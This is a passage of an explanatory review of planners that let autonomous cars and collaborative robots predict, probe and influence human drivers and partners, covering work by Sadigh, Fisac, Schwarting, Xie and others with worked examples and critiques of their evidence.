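Sadigh and colleagues tested the planner with different goals for the other driver's behavior. When the goal was for the driver to slow down, the car merged in front of them. When the goal was for the driver to move sideways, the car blocked two lanes so that the driver would switch to the third. When the goal was for the driver to go first at an intersection, the car backed up slightly. Nobody had programmed any of these moves as signals. Backing up presumably scored well because the fitted driver model avoids getting close to other cars, so more room makes it more likely to go.

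Influencing the other driver also helped the car with ordinary goals. Sadigh and colleagues illustrate this with a lane change, in which a planner that treats the driver as a moving obstacle merges behind, while the planner that accounts for the driver's response merges ahead and relies on the driver to brake.

Ten people, all with at least two years' driving experience, then drove against the planner's car in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In the control condition, the planner's car was rewarded for avoiding collisions and keeping its speed up. In the experimental condition, it was also rewarded for a particular change in the participant's driving. The table gives the results Sadigh reports.

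| Extra goal for the car | The car's move | What participants did | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant drives slower | Merges in front | Drove slower than in the control condition | F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001 |
| Participant moves left, or right | Occupies two lanes | Moved further in the intended direction | F(2, 227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001 |
| Participant crosses first | Backs up at the intersection | Went first more often | χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001 |

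All three effects went in the planned direction, though participants did not match the simulated driver the planner relied on. Ten people cannot supply 160 or 227 independent observations, so the tests must have counted many measurements from each person. The low p-values therefore show that the effects were consistent for these ten drivers, but they are much weaker evidence about drivers in general.

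The study also compared two goals for the car rather than two ways of planning. It shows that a car designed to slow people down can do so in a simulator, but not that the nested calculation was necessary, since a simple rule such as "cut in front" would slow people down too. The better argument for the calculation is that one method produced three quite different manoeuvres from three goals. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, also report that planning around the person's response was more efficient than treating the person as a moving obstacle.

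Sadigh acknowledges that the work was limited to a simple simulator, one human driver at a time, and a single fitted reward for everyone. Sadigh also says that a car on a real road would need to plan further ahead.

### Looking five seconds ahead

Planners of this type usually look about a second ahead, which is too short for overtaking, because the car has to change lanes and speed up well before it gains anything. Planning further ahead takes more computation. It also makes the assumption that the driver knows the car's plan less realistic, since that is plausible for the next half-second but not for the next five seconds.

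*Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) splits the problem into two layers. The upper, strategic layer plans 5 seconds ahead in half-second steps. It reduces the scene to the distance between the cars along the road, their difference in speed, and the autonomous car's position across the road. The software divides these into a grid of 101 × 17 × 43 cells, about 74,000, and works backwards from the last half-second. For each cell, it considers every move the car could make, predicts the other driver's response with the noisy-choice formula, and records in a table the car's best move and the reward it can expect from there on. A second version also tracks the other driver's position across the road, which takes about 227,000 cells even with coarser divisions.

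The lower, tactical layer plans the steering and acceleration for the next half-second, using a realistic model of how a car moves. It scores each plan by adding the reward for that half-second to the table's value for the situation the car would end up in. It can therefore choose a position that brings no immediate gain but leads to a successful pass a few seconds later.

The upper layer is still a leader-follower game, but the driver, as the follower, needs to know much less. At each step, the driver responds to the car's current move without seeing the rest of its plan. The predicted response also accounts for how the car will react, so a driver might close a gap now to make the car give up on it.

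Fisac and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated two-lane highway, with a program as the driver. The car preferred to be ahead and had a target speed slightly above the driver's. They compared it with the tactical layer on its own:

- In an easy merge, where the car began ahead of the driver, both planners merged, but the layered one did so faster.
- In a hard merge, where the car began behind in the next lane, the tactical planner passed the driver but never moved over. The layered planner passed and merged.
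- When the car began behind the driver in the same lane, the tactical planner sped up, braked, and stayed behind. The layered planner changed lanes and passed, reaching 39.94 metres per second, almost 5 above its own target speed.

With the larger table, the car first drove up close behind the driver because, according to the table, the driver might move over to let it through. It changed lanes only if they didn't. Nobody had programmed the car to tailgate. Fisac and colleagues stress that solving the game need not make a car more aggressive, because its behaviour depends on the reward its designer writes. Here the designers had rewarded it for getting ahead.

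The improvement did not come from a longer plan alone. Fisac and colleagues extended the tactical planner's horizon to 2 seconds and started its search from several different manoeuvres, which made it too slow for real-time use, but the car still failed to overtake. The planner predicted the driver's behaviour as if the driver already knew the car's plan for those 2 seconds and would accommodate it, an error that more searching could not correct.

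Fisac and colleagues left Sadigh and colleagues' influence term (the second part of the gradient) out of the lower layer in their main tests, but they also tried putting it back. In the hard merge, the car then moved over before it had passed the driver, and the cars collided. It was similarly aggressive in one version of the overtaking test, and the term made no difference elsewhere. Fisac and colleagues concluded that leaving the term out was better for these manoeuvres. The result comes from a few simulated scenarios, not from crash rates, but it is direct evidence that a planner can rely too heavily on the driver making room.

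The term is also slow to compute. *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* (2021) found that nested planning took about four times as long as planning with a naive human model, and proposes a car that switches between models as it drives.

As in the merge table, the car's decision also depended on how rational it assumed the other driver to be. It overtook with β = 1 in the upper layer but stayed behind with β below 0.3, because a less predictable driver made the manoeuvre too risky.

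### Selfish and generous drivers

Fisac and colleagues kept one reward for the driver and varied how reliably the driver pursued it. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, let the reward differ from person to person. They started from the observation that people often brake to let an oncoming car turn across their path, which a driver who cared only about their own progress would never do.

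They borrowed a measure from psychology, social value orientation, which describes how someone weighs their own reward against another person's. It takes the form of an angle φ (phi):

utility = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × other's reward

A driver at 0° is egoistic and counts only their own reward. A driver at 45° is prosocial and weighs both drivers' rewards equally, while a driver at 90° is altruistic and counts only the other driver's reward. A driver at −45° is competitive and gains from the other driver's loss.

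In the small speed case, an egoistic driver stays at 30 if the car doesn't move over. A prosocial driver, who maximises the sum of the two rewards, slows to 29.5 because this helps the car more than it hurts the driver. A competitive driver speeds up to 30.5 to keep the car from gaining. These differences are small because the driver strongly prefers 30, but they exist before the car has done anything.

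The car infers a driver's angle from how they drive. Its software predicts a path for each candidate angle in a range, compares those paths with what the driver has done so far, and favours the angles whose paths match most closely. It updates the estimate as the driver moves and uses it to predict what the driver will do next.

Schwarting and colleagues also reject the leader-follower assumption for much of traffic, where they argue it is unclear who leads, though they accept it for some intersections, such as a four-way stop where the first to arrive goes first. In their game, both sides choose at the same time, and the planner looks for a Nash equilibrium. Repeated rounds of best responses can take too long to reach one, so they rewrite the linked problems as a single optimisation with the same local solution.

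They tested the predictions on 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101, comparing them with a baseline that treated other cars as obstacles that keep to their lanes. The results below are scaled so that the baseline's squared position error is 1.

| Prediction method | Error |
|---|---|
| No interaction | 1.000 |
| Game, all drivers egoistic | 0.947 |
| Game, best fixed angle for each interaction | 0.821 |
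| Game, angle re-estimated during the interaction | 0.753 |

Only about 5 points of the 25% headline improvement come from the game alone. Most of the gain came from letting drivers differ, and then from letting each driver's angle change over time. This is good evidence against using one fitted reward for every driver, but weaker evidence that drivers play the equilibrium.

It is also unclear what the angle measures. In one recorded merge, the driver in the main lane looked egoistic at 2 seconds, when they left no gap. By 5 seconds they had dropped back and looked more prosocial, and after the merge they closed up and looked egoistic again. Personality does not change that quickly, so the angle may reflect whatever the reward leaves out, such as when the driver noticed the other car. Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers they merged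 between (p < 0.002), which may have as much to do with running out of lane as with personality. Neither point matters much for predicting the next few seconds.

The planning tests used simulated drivers with known angles. In a merge with an altruistic driver at 80°, the car's estimate of the driver's angle was unreliable while the cars were far apart, quickly became accurate when they had to interact, and became less accurate again afterwards. This is because a driver's willingness to yield shows only when someone needs them to yield. In a left turn across traffic, the car waited for two egoistic drivers to pass, then turned in front of a third, altruistic driver, who slowed down.

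### Planners that do not assume the lead

In the small speed case, the car's entire gain depends on committing first. If both sides choose at once, the car takes *v* as given and stays at *u* = 0, the driver stays at 30, and neither would gain by changing alone. The car then earns 0, as it does if the driver commits first. It can earn 4 only if the driver treats its move as settled. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, calls this advantage commitment power and gives the example of a car that nudges forward to claim the right of way.

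Some recent planners still fix the roles in advance. In *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026), one input to the leader-follower controller specifies whether the automated car is the leader. The controller also makes the assumption, standard in game theory but optimistic on the road, that a follower with several equally good replies will pick the one that suits the leader best.

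*Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) lets both the human and the robot be either a leader or a follower. A follower doesn't know what the other side will do, so it picks the action with the best worst case. A leader assumes the other side is a follower and picks its own best action given what a follower would do. In the merge table, a human follower yields, because the worst result of yielding is 0 and the worst result of holding speed is −10. A robot follower waits for the same reason. A human leader therefore holds speed, and a robot leader merges.

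| | Human follows | Human leads |
|---|---|---|
| Robot leads | Robot merges, human yields (3, 1) | Robot merges, human holds speed (−10, −10) |
| Robot follows | Robot waits, human yields (0, 0) | Robot waits, human holds speed (1, 3) |

The four combinations of roles correspond to the four cells of the original table. The crash results when both sides lead, and the needless delay results when both follow. A planner that always assumes the human will follow considers only the first column, so it can't predict the crash. The paper adds a way for roles to change during the interaction, so the model can represent a driver who first holds speed and then gives way.

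*A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2026) drops the roles, as Schwarting and colleagues did. In a generalised Nash equilibrium, each side's choices also limit what the other can do, which suits traffic because two cars cannot occupy the same piece of road at once. The paper argues for this approach partly on grounds of trust, because drivers expect automated cars to be aware of their intentions and to behave consistently and recognisably, and may refuse to accept cars that don't.

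Another way to avoid computing a full equilibrium is to limit how many steps ahead each side reasons. In a level-*k* game, a level-0 player follows a simple rule and each higher level responds to the one below, as in Manning and Horton's number game. *ReWAM* (2026) combines this with a learned model of how the scene will develop. Its inputs are video, a navigation instruction and everyone's current state. It uses one learned model for the car's actions and another for other people's, and each depends on the other. It learns the responses from expert driving, so it needs no hand-written reward for the human.

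However, the robot's decision can change with the chosen depth of reasoning. Suppose that at level 0 the robot merges and the human holds speed. A level-1 robot waits because it expects the human to hold speed. A level-2 robot merges because it expects a level-1 human, who expects the robot to merge and therefore yields. A level-3 robot waits again. Limited reasoning is probably closer to how people drive, as the 2026 survey suggests, but someone still has to find out how many steps of reasoning a particular driver takes.

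Other planners don't specify a game, but learn from data to forecast how the other driver will respond to the car's own plan. Mustafa and colleagues describe this as a compromise between a realistic account of interaction and one that a computer can solve in time. They note that such planners drive more assertively than those that forecast before planning. The question of who leads still remains. *Multimodal Probabilistic Model-Based Planning for Human-Robot Interaction* (2017), an early example in which two cars swap lanes, points out that its learned model allows the human to know the robot's next action before choosing their own. It also assumes that both sides are already signalling that they want to swap.

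### When the driver does not respond as predicted

A driver who accepts the follower's role may still fail to respond because they haven't seen what the car is doing. In the small speed case, a driver who is looking at a phone stays at 30, and a car that has moved over by 4 earns −4. If a share *p* of drivers are attentive, the planned move earns 8*p* − 4 on average, which is positive only if more than half are attentive. A planner given *p* would instead move over by 4*p* and earn 4*p*² on average. With half the drivers attentive, it would move over by 2 and earn 1.

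A response-aware planner can avoid being reckless by allowing for drivers who fail to react, which leads it to choose moves that depend less on their reactions. Sadigh and colleagues' planner could not do this because it predicted a single best response. Sadigh names planning with a range of possible responses as a next step.

The main defence of the simple version is that the car replans. Sadigh argues that over a short enough horizon a driver can extrapolate what the car is about to do, and that the car commits to only one step at a time. If the driver doesn't slow down, the car will detect that the gap hasn't opened and can return to its lane. This defence is reasonable at the start of a merge, when backing out is easy. It gets weaker as the car moves over and has less room to back out.

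Replanning gives the planner fresh positions and speeds but leaves its human model unchanged, so it corrects less than it seems to. For example, Fisac and colleagues paired their 2-second tactical planner with a simulated driver who held a steady 24 metres per second whatever the planner's car did. At every step, the planner wrongly predicted that the driver was about to accelerate as hard as possible. The planner's car braked abruptly and stayed behind.

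The same thing happens in the small speed case. The planner predicts 22, but the real driver slows only to 28. If the planner keeps its old model, it will move over by 4 and earn −2 again. To do better, it has to use the observed speed to revise its model. If it works out that each unit takes only 0.5 off the driver's speed, it will move over by 1 and earn 0.25.

A leader-follower plan is optimal for a particular belief about how the follower will respond, and the leader chooses its first move partly because of the moves it plans to make later. If the leader revises that belief partway through, the plan may no longer be the best one available. *When the Correct Model Fails* (2025) examines when leader-follower solutions remain optimal under such updates, both for plans that fix a sequence of moves in advance and for plans that make each move depend on the current state.

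A planner that plays a simultaneous game doesn't assume the driver will let it lead, but it still needs a good human model. Schwarting and colleagues' equilibrium depends on a fitted reward and an estimated angle, and the 2026 survey lists specifying people's rewards as one of the hard parts of any game-theoretic approach. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* similarly concludes that a planner that leads merges in dense traffic needs a reliable model of how followers respond, though it merged efficiently in simulation.

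The objections therefore mainly concern how confidently a car should act on its prediction. During a merge, the car has a few seconds to determine whether this driver is responding. In a later version of the lane change that Sadigh describes, the car merges ahead of an attentive driver but gives up the merge if it detects that the driver is distracted.

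## Acting to learn what the person wants

Before a car can give up a merge because the other driver is distracted, it has to find out that the driver is distracted. Watching may not be enough, because attentive and distracted drivers both hold their lane and speed on an open stretch of road. The same problem comes up in cooking, where people making pancakes and people making muffins both start by mixing batter. An agent can only tell the possibilities apart when they lead to different actions, but it can sometimes create a situation where they do. If the car moves slightly towards the next lane, an attentive driver will probably brake and a distracted one probably won't.

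### How much a nudge reveals

The agent starts with a belief *b*, which gives a probability to each type of person it might be dealing with. When it takes action *a* and sees the response, it updates the belief using Bayes' rule:

b′(*k*) ∝ b(*k*) × P(response | *a*, *k*)

Here *k* is the type, and the new probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Entropy measures how unsure the agent is:

H(b) = −Σ b(*k*) × log₂ b(*k*)

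It is 0 bits when the agent is certain and 1 bit when two types are equally likely.

Suppose attentive and distracted drivers are equally likely, and a nudge makes an attentive driver brake with probability 0.9 and a distracted one with probability 0.1. The probability that the driver is attentive rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 0.9, if they brake and falls to 0.1 if they don't. Either way, the entropy drops from 1 bit to 0.47, so the nudge has an expected information gain of 0.53 bits. If the car stays in its lane and both types then act alike, the belief stays at 50–50 and the gain is zero.

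To make a planner look for such actions, a designer can add the expected gain to the task reward. The planner then maximises

R(*a*) + λ × (H(b) − expected H(b′))

where R(*a*) is the expected task reward and λ sets how much of it the agent would give up for one bit. If the nudge costs the car 0.4 in task reward, the car will nudge only when λ is above about 0.75.

The agent learns less from a second nudge. If the driver braked after the first, the expected information gain from another is only 0.21 bits. *When to Probe and When to Act* (2026) describes a driving planner that uses these diminishing returns. As the planner becomes more certain, it gives up less task performance to gain information, so it needs no separate rule for when to stop probing.

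Information gain only roughly indicates how useful information is. In the merge table, merging beats waiting only if the human yields with a probability above 85%. Suppose each type is as likely to yield to a full merge as to brake for a nudge. If the human brakes after one nudge, the chance of yielding is 82%, so the car should still wait, as it would have without the nudge. If the human brakes after a second nudge too, the chance rises to 89%, and the car should merge. The first nudge therefore removes more than half the uncertainty but helps only if the car is prepared to nudge again.

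A planner that considered every future response and decision would take this into account. Control theorists call this dual control, because each action both does the task and gathers information. In *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, Hu and Fisac (2022) note that dual control balances the two optimally but is intractable to compute for general interactive motion planning. They developed an approximation and tested it on simulated driving. Adding an entropy bonus is simpler but requires choosing λ.

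### Probing other drivers

In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (2016), Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues applied the entropy bonus to driving. They used the nested planner from their earlier work to predict how each type of driver would respond to a plan, and added the expected information gain to the car's reward. They represented attentive drivers with a model fitted to recordings, and distracted drivers with the same model but less weight on avoiding collisions. This treats a driver who hasn't seen the car as one who cares less about hitting it, which is psychologically unrealistic but gives a similar prediction.

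The planner produced a different probe in each of three scenarios. On a highway, the car nudged into the other driver's lane or, if the driver was behind it, braked. At an intersection, it inched forward. A passive version of the car updated its estimate of the driver's attentiveness in the same way but planned only to avoid collisions. In tests with simulated drivers, the probing car's estimate was more accurate in every scenario, and the passive car sometimes mistook distracted drivers for attentive ones or the reverse.

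Eight people aged 21 to 26 then drove in the same kind of simulator as in the group's study of influence. Each encountered both versions of the car, sometimes while paying attention and sometimes while playing a game on a phone. Averaged over both versions, the car's estimate of the probability that the driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. The probing car's estimates were more accurate than the other version's in both conditions (p < 0.0001 for every comparison). As in the earlier study, the low p-values provide little evidence about drivers in general.

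When the car learned that the driver was distracted, it moved back into its own lane, braked less sharply, or stopped at the intersection and even backed up. The study measured how accurate the car's belief about the driver was, not whether the trip went better, but Sadigh and colleagues report in their 2018 paper that probing also improved efficiency.

An action that an agent takes to learn what a person wants can also help that person. Sadigh describes a simulated car that needs to determine whether the driver beside it wants to merge. The car slows down and shifts away to make room, and a driver who wants to merge starts to move over. The driver finished the merge sooner than with a passive car, although the car's reward did not include helping the driver.

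Passive observation can lead a car to the wrong conclusion about what a driver wants, not just leave it unsure. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023) simulated a human-driven car following an automated one. The human driver wants to travel at 25 metres per second but is stuck behind the automated car, which is doing about 20, so a passive observer concludes that the driver wants to go 20.

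The automated car considered 30 possible desired speeds for the follower, all equally likely at first, and alternated between 5 seconds of watching and 5 seconds of probing. It chose the probes that it expected to change these probabilities the most. After 50 seconds, its most likely estimate was 23.56 metres per second, against 19.86 for a car that only watched. Because the cars were set to influence only drivers who wanted to go faster than 23 metres per second, the car that only watched would not have tried to influence the follower. The probing car slowed down to block the follower next to a gap in the inner lane, and the follower changed lanes and sped up by 20%.

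In a second simulation, the car had to learn how much space the follower liked to leave, so it could open a gap for them in the next lane. It estimated 48 metres after 70 seconds of alternating, while the passive car estimated 109 metres. Real drivers on US Highway 101 leave about 42 metres at that speed. With the better estimate, the car could open a smaller gap, and background traffic braked and accelerated 38% less in total. Both simulations replaced the human driver with a standard formula whose preferences never changed.

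### Critical decision points

A robot working with someone on a longer task can also choose which decisions to leave to them. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) look for what they call critical decision points, where people with different goals would do different things next.

The robot has a fixed list of possible goals and, for each goal, a bank of policies that a person might follow to reach it. Averaging the policies in a bank gives the probability of each next action for that goal. The robot then measures how much the goals disagree in situation *s*, given the history *H* of what has happened so far (not the entropy H above):

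M(*s*, *H*) = Σ D(π_i, π_j), summed over all pairs of goals

π_i is the averaged policy for goal *i*, and D measures the distance between two sets of probabilities. A situation is a critical decision point if M is above a chosen threshold. Take total variation distance, which is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for policies that never choose the same action. If three recipes all call for fetching a spoon next, M is 0. If two call for adding kale to a bowl and the third for adding it to a pan, M is 2, and if each calls for a different container, M is 3.

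Unlike information gain, M doesn't depend on what the robot currently believes. In the driving example, M for a nudge is 0.8 no matter how many times the driver has already braked. So the robot can work out the critical points in advance, but they may distinguish between goals it has already ruled out.

The robot uses a receding-horizon planner to get the person to a critical point. It builds a tree of possible futures in which its own moves alternate with the person's likely responses, and scores the end of each branch for task progress and informativeness. It takes the first step of the best branch, then updates its belief and replans, much as the driving planners do.

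The main test was a simulated kitchen with 30 recipes. The person and the robot took turns, and only the person knew the recipe. The planner looked four moves ahead and considered the five most likely actions at each move. Its task score favoured actions that fit many recipes. For example, if the ingredients gathered so far suit both a salad and a stew, the robot fetches another ingredient that both use and leaves the person to put the kale in the bowl or the pan. This works partly because nobody could repeat a step or skip a turn, so once the robot had done the shared steps, the person had to take one that helped reveal the recipe.

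Ghose and colleagues compared their planner with three others: an information-gain planner based on the 2016 driving work, a version of their own planner that ignored history, and Bayesian Delegation, which infers the goal from observations without acting to reveal it. The simulated recipes took an average of 18.7 steps with none wasted. The table shows how many extra steps each method needed, including in two trials with a real robot arm.

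| Method | Simulation, average | Robot arm, smoothie | Robot arm, parfait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical decision points with history | 0.70 | 1 | 3 |
| Information gain | 7.02 | 7 | 8 |
| Critical decision points without history | 9.46 | 7 | 8 |
| Bayesian Delegation | 11.0 | 10 | 10 |

In simulation, the full method usually made its first correct guess in the first third of the task and its last wrong guess around the middle.

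It is less clear that the disagreement measure produced these results. In the kitchen, the planner scored a possible future's informativeness by how much it would change the planner's belief, a measure close to information gain. When Ghose and colleagues removed that score and kept only the preference for general actions, the robot still predicted the recipe well, though it wasted more steps. With only the informativeness score, it predicted poorly. So doing the shared steps first seems to have revealed a lot by itself. The comparison also favoured the new method somewhat, because Bayesian Delegation was designed for partners who act at the same time and looked only two moves ahead.

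The second test was a game of hide-and-seek in which each robot saw only what was in front of its camera. The hider followed one of several routes and dodged whenever it spotted the seeker. The seeker knew the possible routes, but not which one the hider was following, and had a map of the places where they diverged. It would show itself to drive the hider towards one of these places, then move out of view so that the hider returned to its route and revealed which one it was. In four simulated environments, with 20 games each, the seeker caught the hider faster this way than by exploring at random or heading straight for it.

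In 30 games with real wheeled robots, the seeker needed 27 time steps on average. Random exploration took 39 steps longer, and direct pursuit took 24 steps longer.

Neither test on real robots used outside participants. A researcher acted as the cooking partner and announced each action aloud, and a researcher steered the hider along an assigned route. The tests show that the method can run on real hardware, but not that it works with people who have their own plans.

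### What probing costs

Probing can take too long to be useful. The simulated car needed 50 seconds to estimate a driver's preferred speed, but a merge takes only a few seconds. Probing is also risky, because a nudge is most dangerous when the driver is distracted, which is what it is meant to detect. Sadigh found that the car's reward, which balanced safety against reaching the car's goal, was not protective enough, and in some cases the car got dangerously close to the human's car or even collided with it.

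One remedy is to limit how bad a probe's worst outcomes can be. In *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving*, Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu (2026) describe a planner that simulates many possible futures for each plan and caps the average penalty for the worst 5%. It completed 96% of 500 simulated merges, compared with 82% for Wang and colleagues' method, and took 2.0 seconds on average instead of 6.8. It also used a more detailed model of drivers' intentions, so the cap may not explain the whole difference. In dense, fast traffic, the planner had little room to probe, and it sometimes misjudged aggressive drivers and crashed.

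A driver who brakes for a car that was only testing them is also inconvenienced for nothing, and Sadigh and colleagues did not test whether people would accept this. Fetching an ingredient that the person needs anyway inconveniences them much less. Where people can talk, the robot can ask. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a robot asks a question only when its entropy over the person's goals exceeds a threshold representing the burden of interrupting. If that threshold were 2 bits, the robot would ask while more than four equally likely goals remained. It then picks the question whose possible answers would best divide the goals.

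A list of types or goals can also leave out the right one. If a car's model includes only attentive drivers who brake and distracted drivers who don't, it will classify an attentive driver who sees the nudge and refuses to brake as distracted. Even a complete list doesn't help much if the person changes. After the driver brakes in response to three nudges, the car's estimated odds that the driver is attentive are 729 to 1. If the driver then picks up a phone, the estimate returns to even odds only after three ignored nudges.

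*I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a kitchen robot that detects a change of goal by looking for contradictions in the person's actions. The robot tracks several subsets of the person's past actions, any of which might still be relevant. If none of them fits any recipe, it infers that the person has switched, and keeps the largest set of common steps that would suit a new recipe. In simulations of all 870 possible switches from one of 30 recipes to another, the method identified the new recipe sooner than a passive method designed for changing goals. Information gain and the earlier version of critical decision points, which both assume a fixed goal, did poorly. The method needed 2 to 5 seconds of computing for each robot action, which is acceptable in a kitchen but too slow for highway driving.

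People may also notice that they are being tested. Sadigh and colleagues point out that probing might make a defensive driver more aggressive. If a car backs off whenever its nudge gets no reaction, an attentive driver who would rather go first can also hold speed and pass for distracted. Once attentive drivers brake as rarely as distracted ones, the car can't tell the two apart by nudging. Drivers who meet such cars every day have plenty of chances to learn to do this.

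## Steering a partner's strategy from one encounter to the next

A driver who has learned to hold speed whenever an automated car edges toward their lane will probably do the same to the next car that tries it. The change in behavior outlasts the encounter, meaning one complete interaction, such as a merge or a game. Most of the planners described so far cannot represent such lasting changes because they predict only what a person will do in the next few seconds.

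An agent can change a person's next action or the strategy behind their later actions, and a move that achieves one may undermine the other. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an automated car that has to slow the traffic behind it near roadworks. If it brakes for no apparent reason, the driver behind brakes too, but goes around the car without hesitating the next time they meet. Slowing gradually might have had less effect the first time, but the driver would have been more likely to keep following.

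### Losing one round to win nine

Suppose a robot and a partner each choose target A or target B, ten times in a row. The robot earns 1 if both choose A, 3 if both choose B, and 0 if they differ. The partner starts with A and from then on copies the robot's previous choice.

A robot that maximises its reward in each round separately will choose A, because the partner is there. The partner copies it, so the robot keeps choosing A and earns 1 in each of the ten rounds, or 10 in total. If the robot chooses B in the first round, it earns nothing, but the partner then moves to B. By staying there, the robot earns 3 in each of the remaining nine rounds, or 27 in total. Even over just two rounds, the robot earns more by starting with B: 3 instead of 2.

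The partner's strategy in each round is either "A" or "B". Here the partner follows a fixed response rule, "copy the last choice", so the robot's choice in one round determines the partner's strategy in the next. But the robot has to know the rule, as the totals for two other rules show. The partner starts at A in every case.

| Partner's response rule | Robot always chooses A | Robot always chooses B | Best possible |
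|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the robot's last choice | 10 | 27 | 27, by always choosing B |
| Avoid the robot's last choice | 1 | 0 | 20, by alternating A and B |
| Stay with A | 10 | 0 | 10, by always choosing A |

Always choosing B is the best policy with a copier and the worst with anyone else in the table.

### Learning strategies that nobody has labelled

Xie and colleagues' method, LILI (learning and influencing latent intent), is for a robot that isn't given the partner's strategies or the response rule. The robot has only a record of the situations it was in, the actions it took and the rewards it received in each encounter. The method assumes that the partner keeps one strategy throughout an encounter and may switch before the next.

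It has three parts, which learn together. The first is an encoder, a neural network that takes the record of the last encounter and produces a short list of numbers, *z*, as a prediction of the partner's strategy in the next one. Nobody observes the strategy itself, so *z* can't be checked against it. The encoder is therefore trained with a second network, the decoder, which uses *z* and the robot's situation and action at each step of the new encounter to predict the next situation and the reward. Training adjusts both networks to make these predictions more accurate. In the two-target game, choosing B earns a reward of 3 if the partner is at B and 0 otherwise, so the decoder can predict the reward only if *z* differs between the two cases. The numbers in *z* don't have to match anything a person would recognise as a strategy.

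The third part is the robot's policy, which chooses actions based on the situation and *z*. Reinforcement learning trains it to maximise

Σ γ^*i* × (expected reward in encounter *i*)

where γ (gamma) is the discount factor for later encounters. Influence needs no special reward, since a policy that moves the partner to a better strategy collects more later on. It does need a γ that is high enough. If the two-target game with a copier went on forever, always choosing A would be worth 1/(1 − γ) and always choosing B would be worth 3γ/(1 − γ), so a robot with γ below one third would stay with A.

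Xie and colleagues compared LILI with a version that maximised only the reward in the current encounter. In one simulation, the agent chased a hidden target that moved one step around a circle after each encounter, clockwise if the agent had finished inside the circle and anticlockwise if it had finished outside. The short-sighted version learned to reach the target accurately wherever the target went. LILI learned to stop slightly short of the target or go slightly past it, which kept the target moving back and forth near the agent's starting point, and it earned more reward. In the other simulations, all of the partner's strategies were equally good for the agent, so influencing the partner brought no benefit and the two versions did equally well.

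They also had two robot arms play air hockey. The striker aimed away from wherever the blocker had last blocked, and the blocker earned a bonus for blocking on the left. LILI blocked 91% of the last 100 shots, compared with 44% for ordinary reinforcement learning that did not model the striker. The striker aimed left, middle and right equally often against the short-sighted version, but aimed left 41% of the time against LILI. The maximum was about half, because the striker never aimed at the same place twice in a row. LILI's solution was much like alternating between A and B with a partner who avoids the last choice.

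All of these partners were programs that followed fixed rules. The only human opponent was an expert who took 40 shots at each of two blockers and, like the robot striker, aimed away from the last block. The short-sighted version of LILI blocked 29 of the 40 shots, and ordinary reinforcement learning blocked 18. The full version was too brittle to play against people because it had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which failed when a person's shot was slightly off. So the experiment showed that the learned strategies helped to predict a person, but not that the robot could steer one. Hong and colleagues later compared their own method with a version of LILI that learns from recordings.

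### Keeping a partner predictable

LILI has to learn how the partner moves between strategies as well as how to respond to each one, which can take a great many encounters. Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, suggest making the problem easier by getting the partner to stick to one strategy. They compare this to beach volleyball, where a player who steps away from a ball that lands between two teammates makes it clear who should take it. Their method, SILI, keeps LILI's encoder and decoder but changes the reward to

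(1 − *w*) × task reward − *w* × *d*

where *d* is the distance between the partner's last two predicted strategies and *w* sets the importance of stability. In the simplest version, *d* is 0 if the predicted strategy is the same as before and 1 if it has changed.

Wang and colleagues tested SILI in seven simulated tasks without human participants. In one, an agent had to find the right landmark from a scripted speaker's messages, and the speaker kept the same code only if the agent passed close by. SILI learned to make this detour after about 250 encounters. LILI learned it after about 1,250 but soon stopped making it, because the detour lowered its reward at first. In a driving task, the agent had to overtake a slower car that changed lanes in response to how the agent had last overtaken it, and SILI was the only method that learned to avoid every collision.

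Keeping a partner's strategy stable can reduce the robot's task reward. With a partner who avoids the robot's last choice, alternating between A and B earns 4 every two rounds but changes the partner's strategy twice. SILI's reward for those two rounds is 4(1 − *w*) − 2*w*, which is negative if *w* is above two thirds. The robot would then get a higher SILI reward by always choosing B, which keeps the partner at A and earns nothing from the task. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that stabilising a partner is not always possible. They say that stabilising should not reduce the task reward in the long run if the robot can hold the partner at a strategy that is at least as good for the robot as any other.

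### Partners who respond in different ways

LILI and SILI both assume a single response rule, but one person may copy the robot while another avoids it. In *RILI*, Parekh, Habibian and Losey (2022) therefore trained the robot with several scripted partners who followed different rules and switched without warning. They also gave the encoder the last four encounters instead of one. If the robot chose B and the partner then chose B, that round alone wouldn't show whether the partner was copying the robot or just liked B, but a few more rounds with different choices usually would.

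For a new partner, the robot keeps its policy fixed and retrains only the encoder and decoder. It then predicts the reward with this partner for a varied sample of its past behaviors, and repeats the one with the highest predicted reward. This is much faster than learning from scratch, but it can fail if none of the robot's past behaviors suits the new partner.

In the study with people, a robot arm pushed four coloured blocks different distances across a table, and the participant stacked them. The robot's reward was higher the closer the tower came to a design hidden from the participant. Eighteen people built 35 towers each, half of them with RILI and half with SILI. Parekh and colleagues worried that everyone would put the nearest block at the bottom, so they told participants which pattern to follow: top down, middle out, or from the ends inwards. The robot had practised with partners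 who used the first two. RILI's reward was significantly higher than SILI's over the last five towers (p < 0.001), partly because SILI often left all the blocks at about the same distance, which gave people nothing to respond to.

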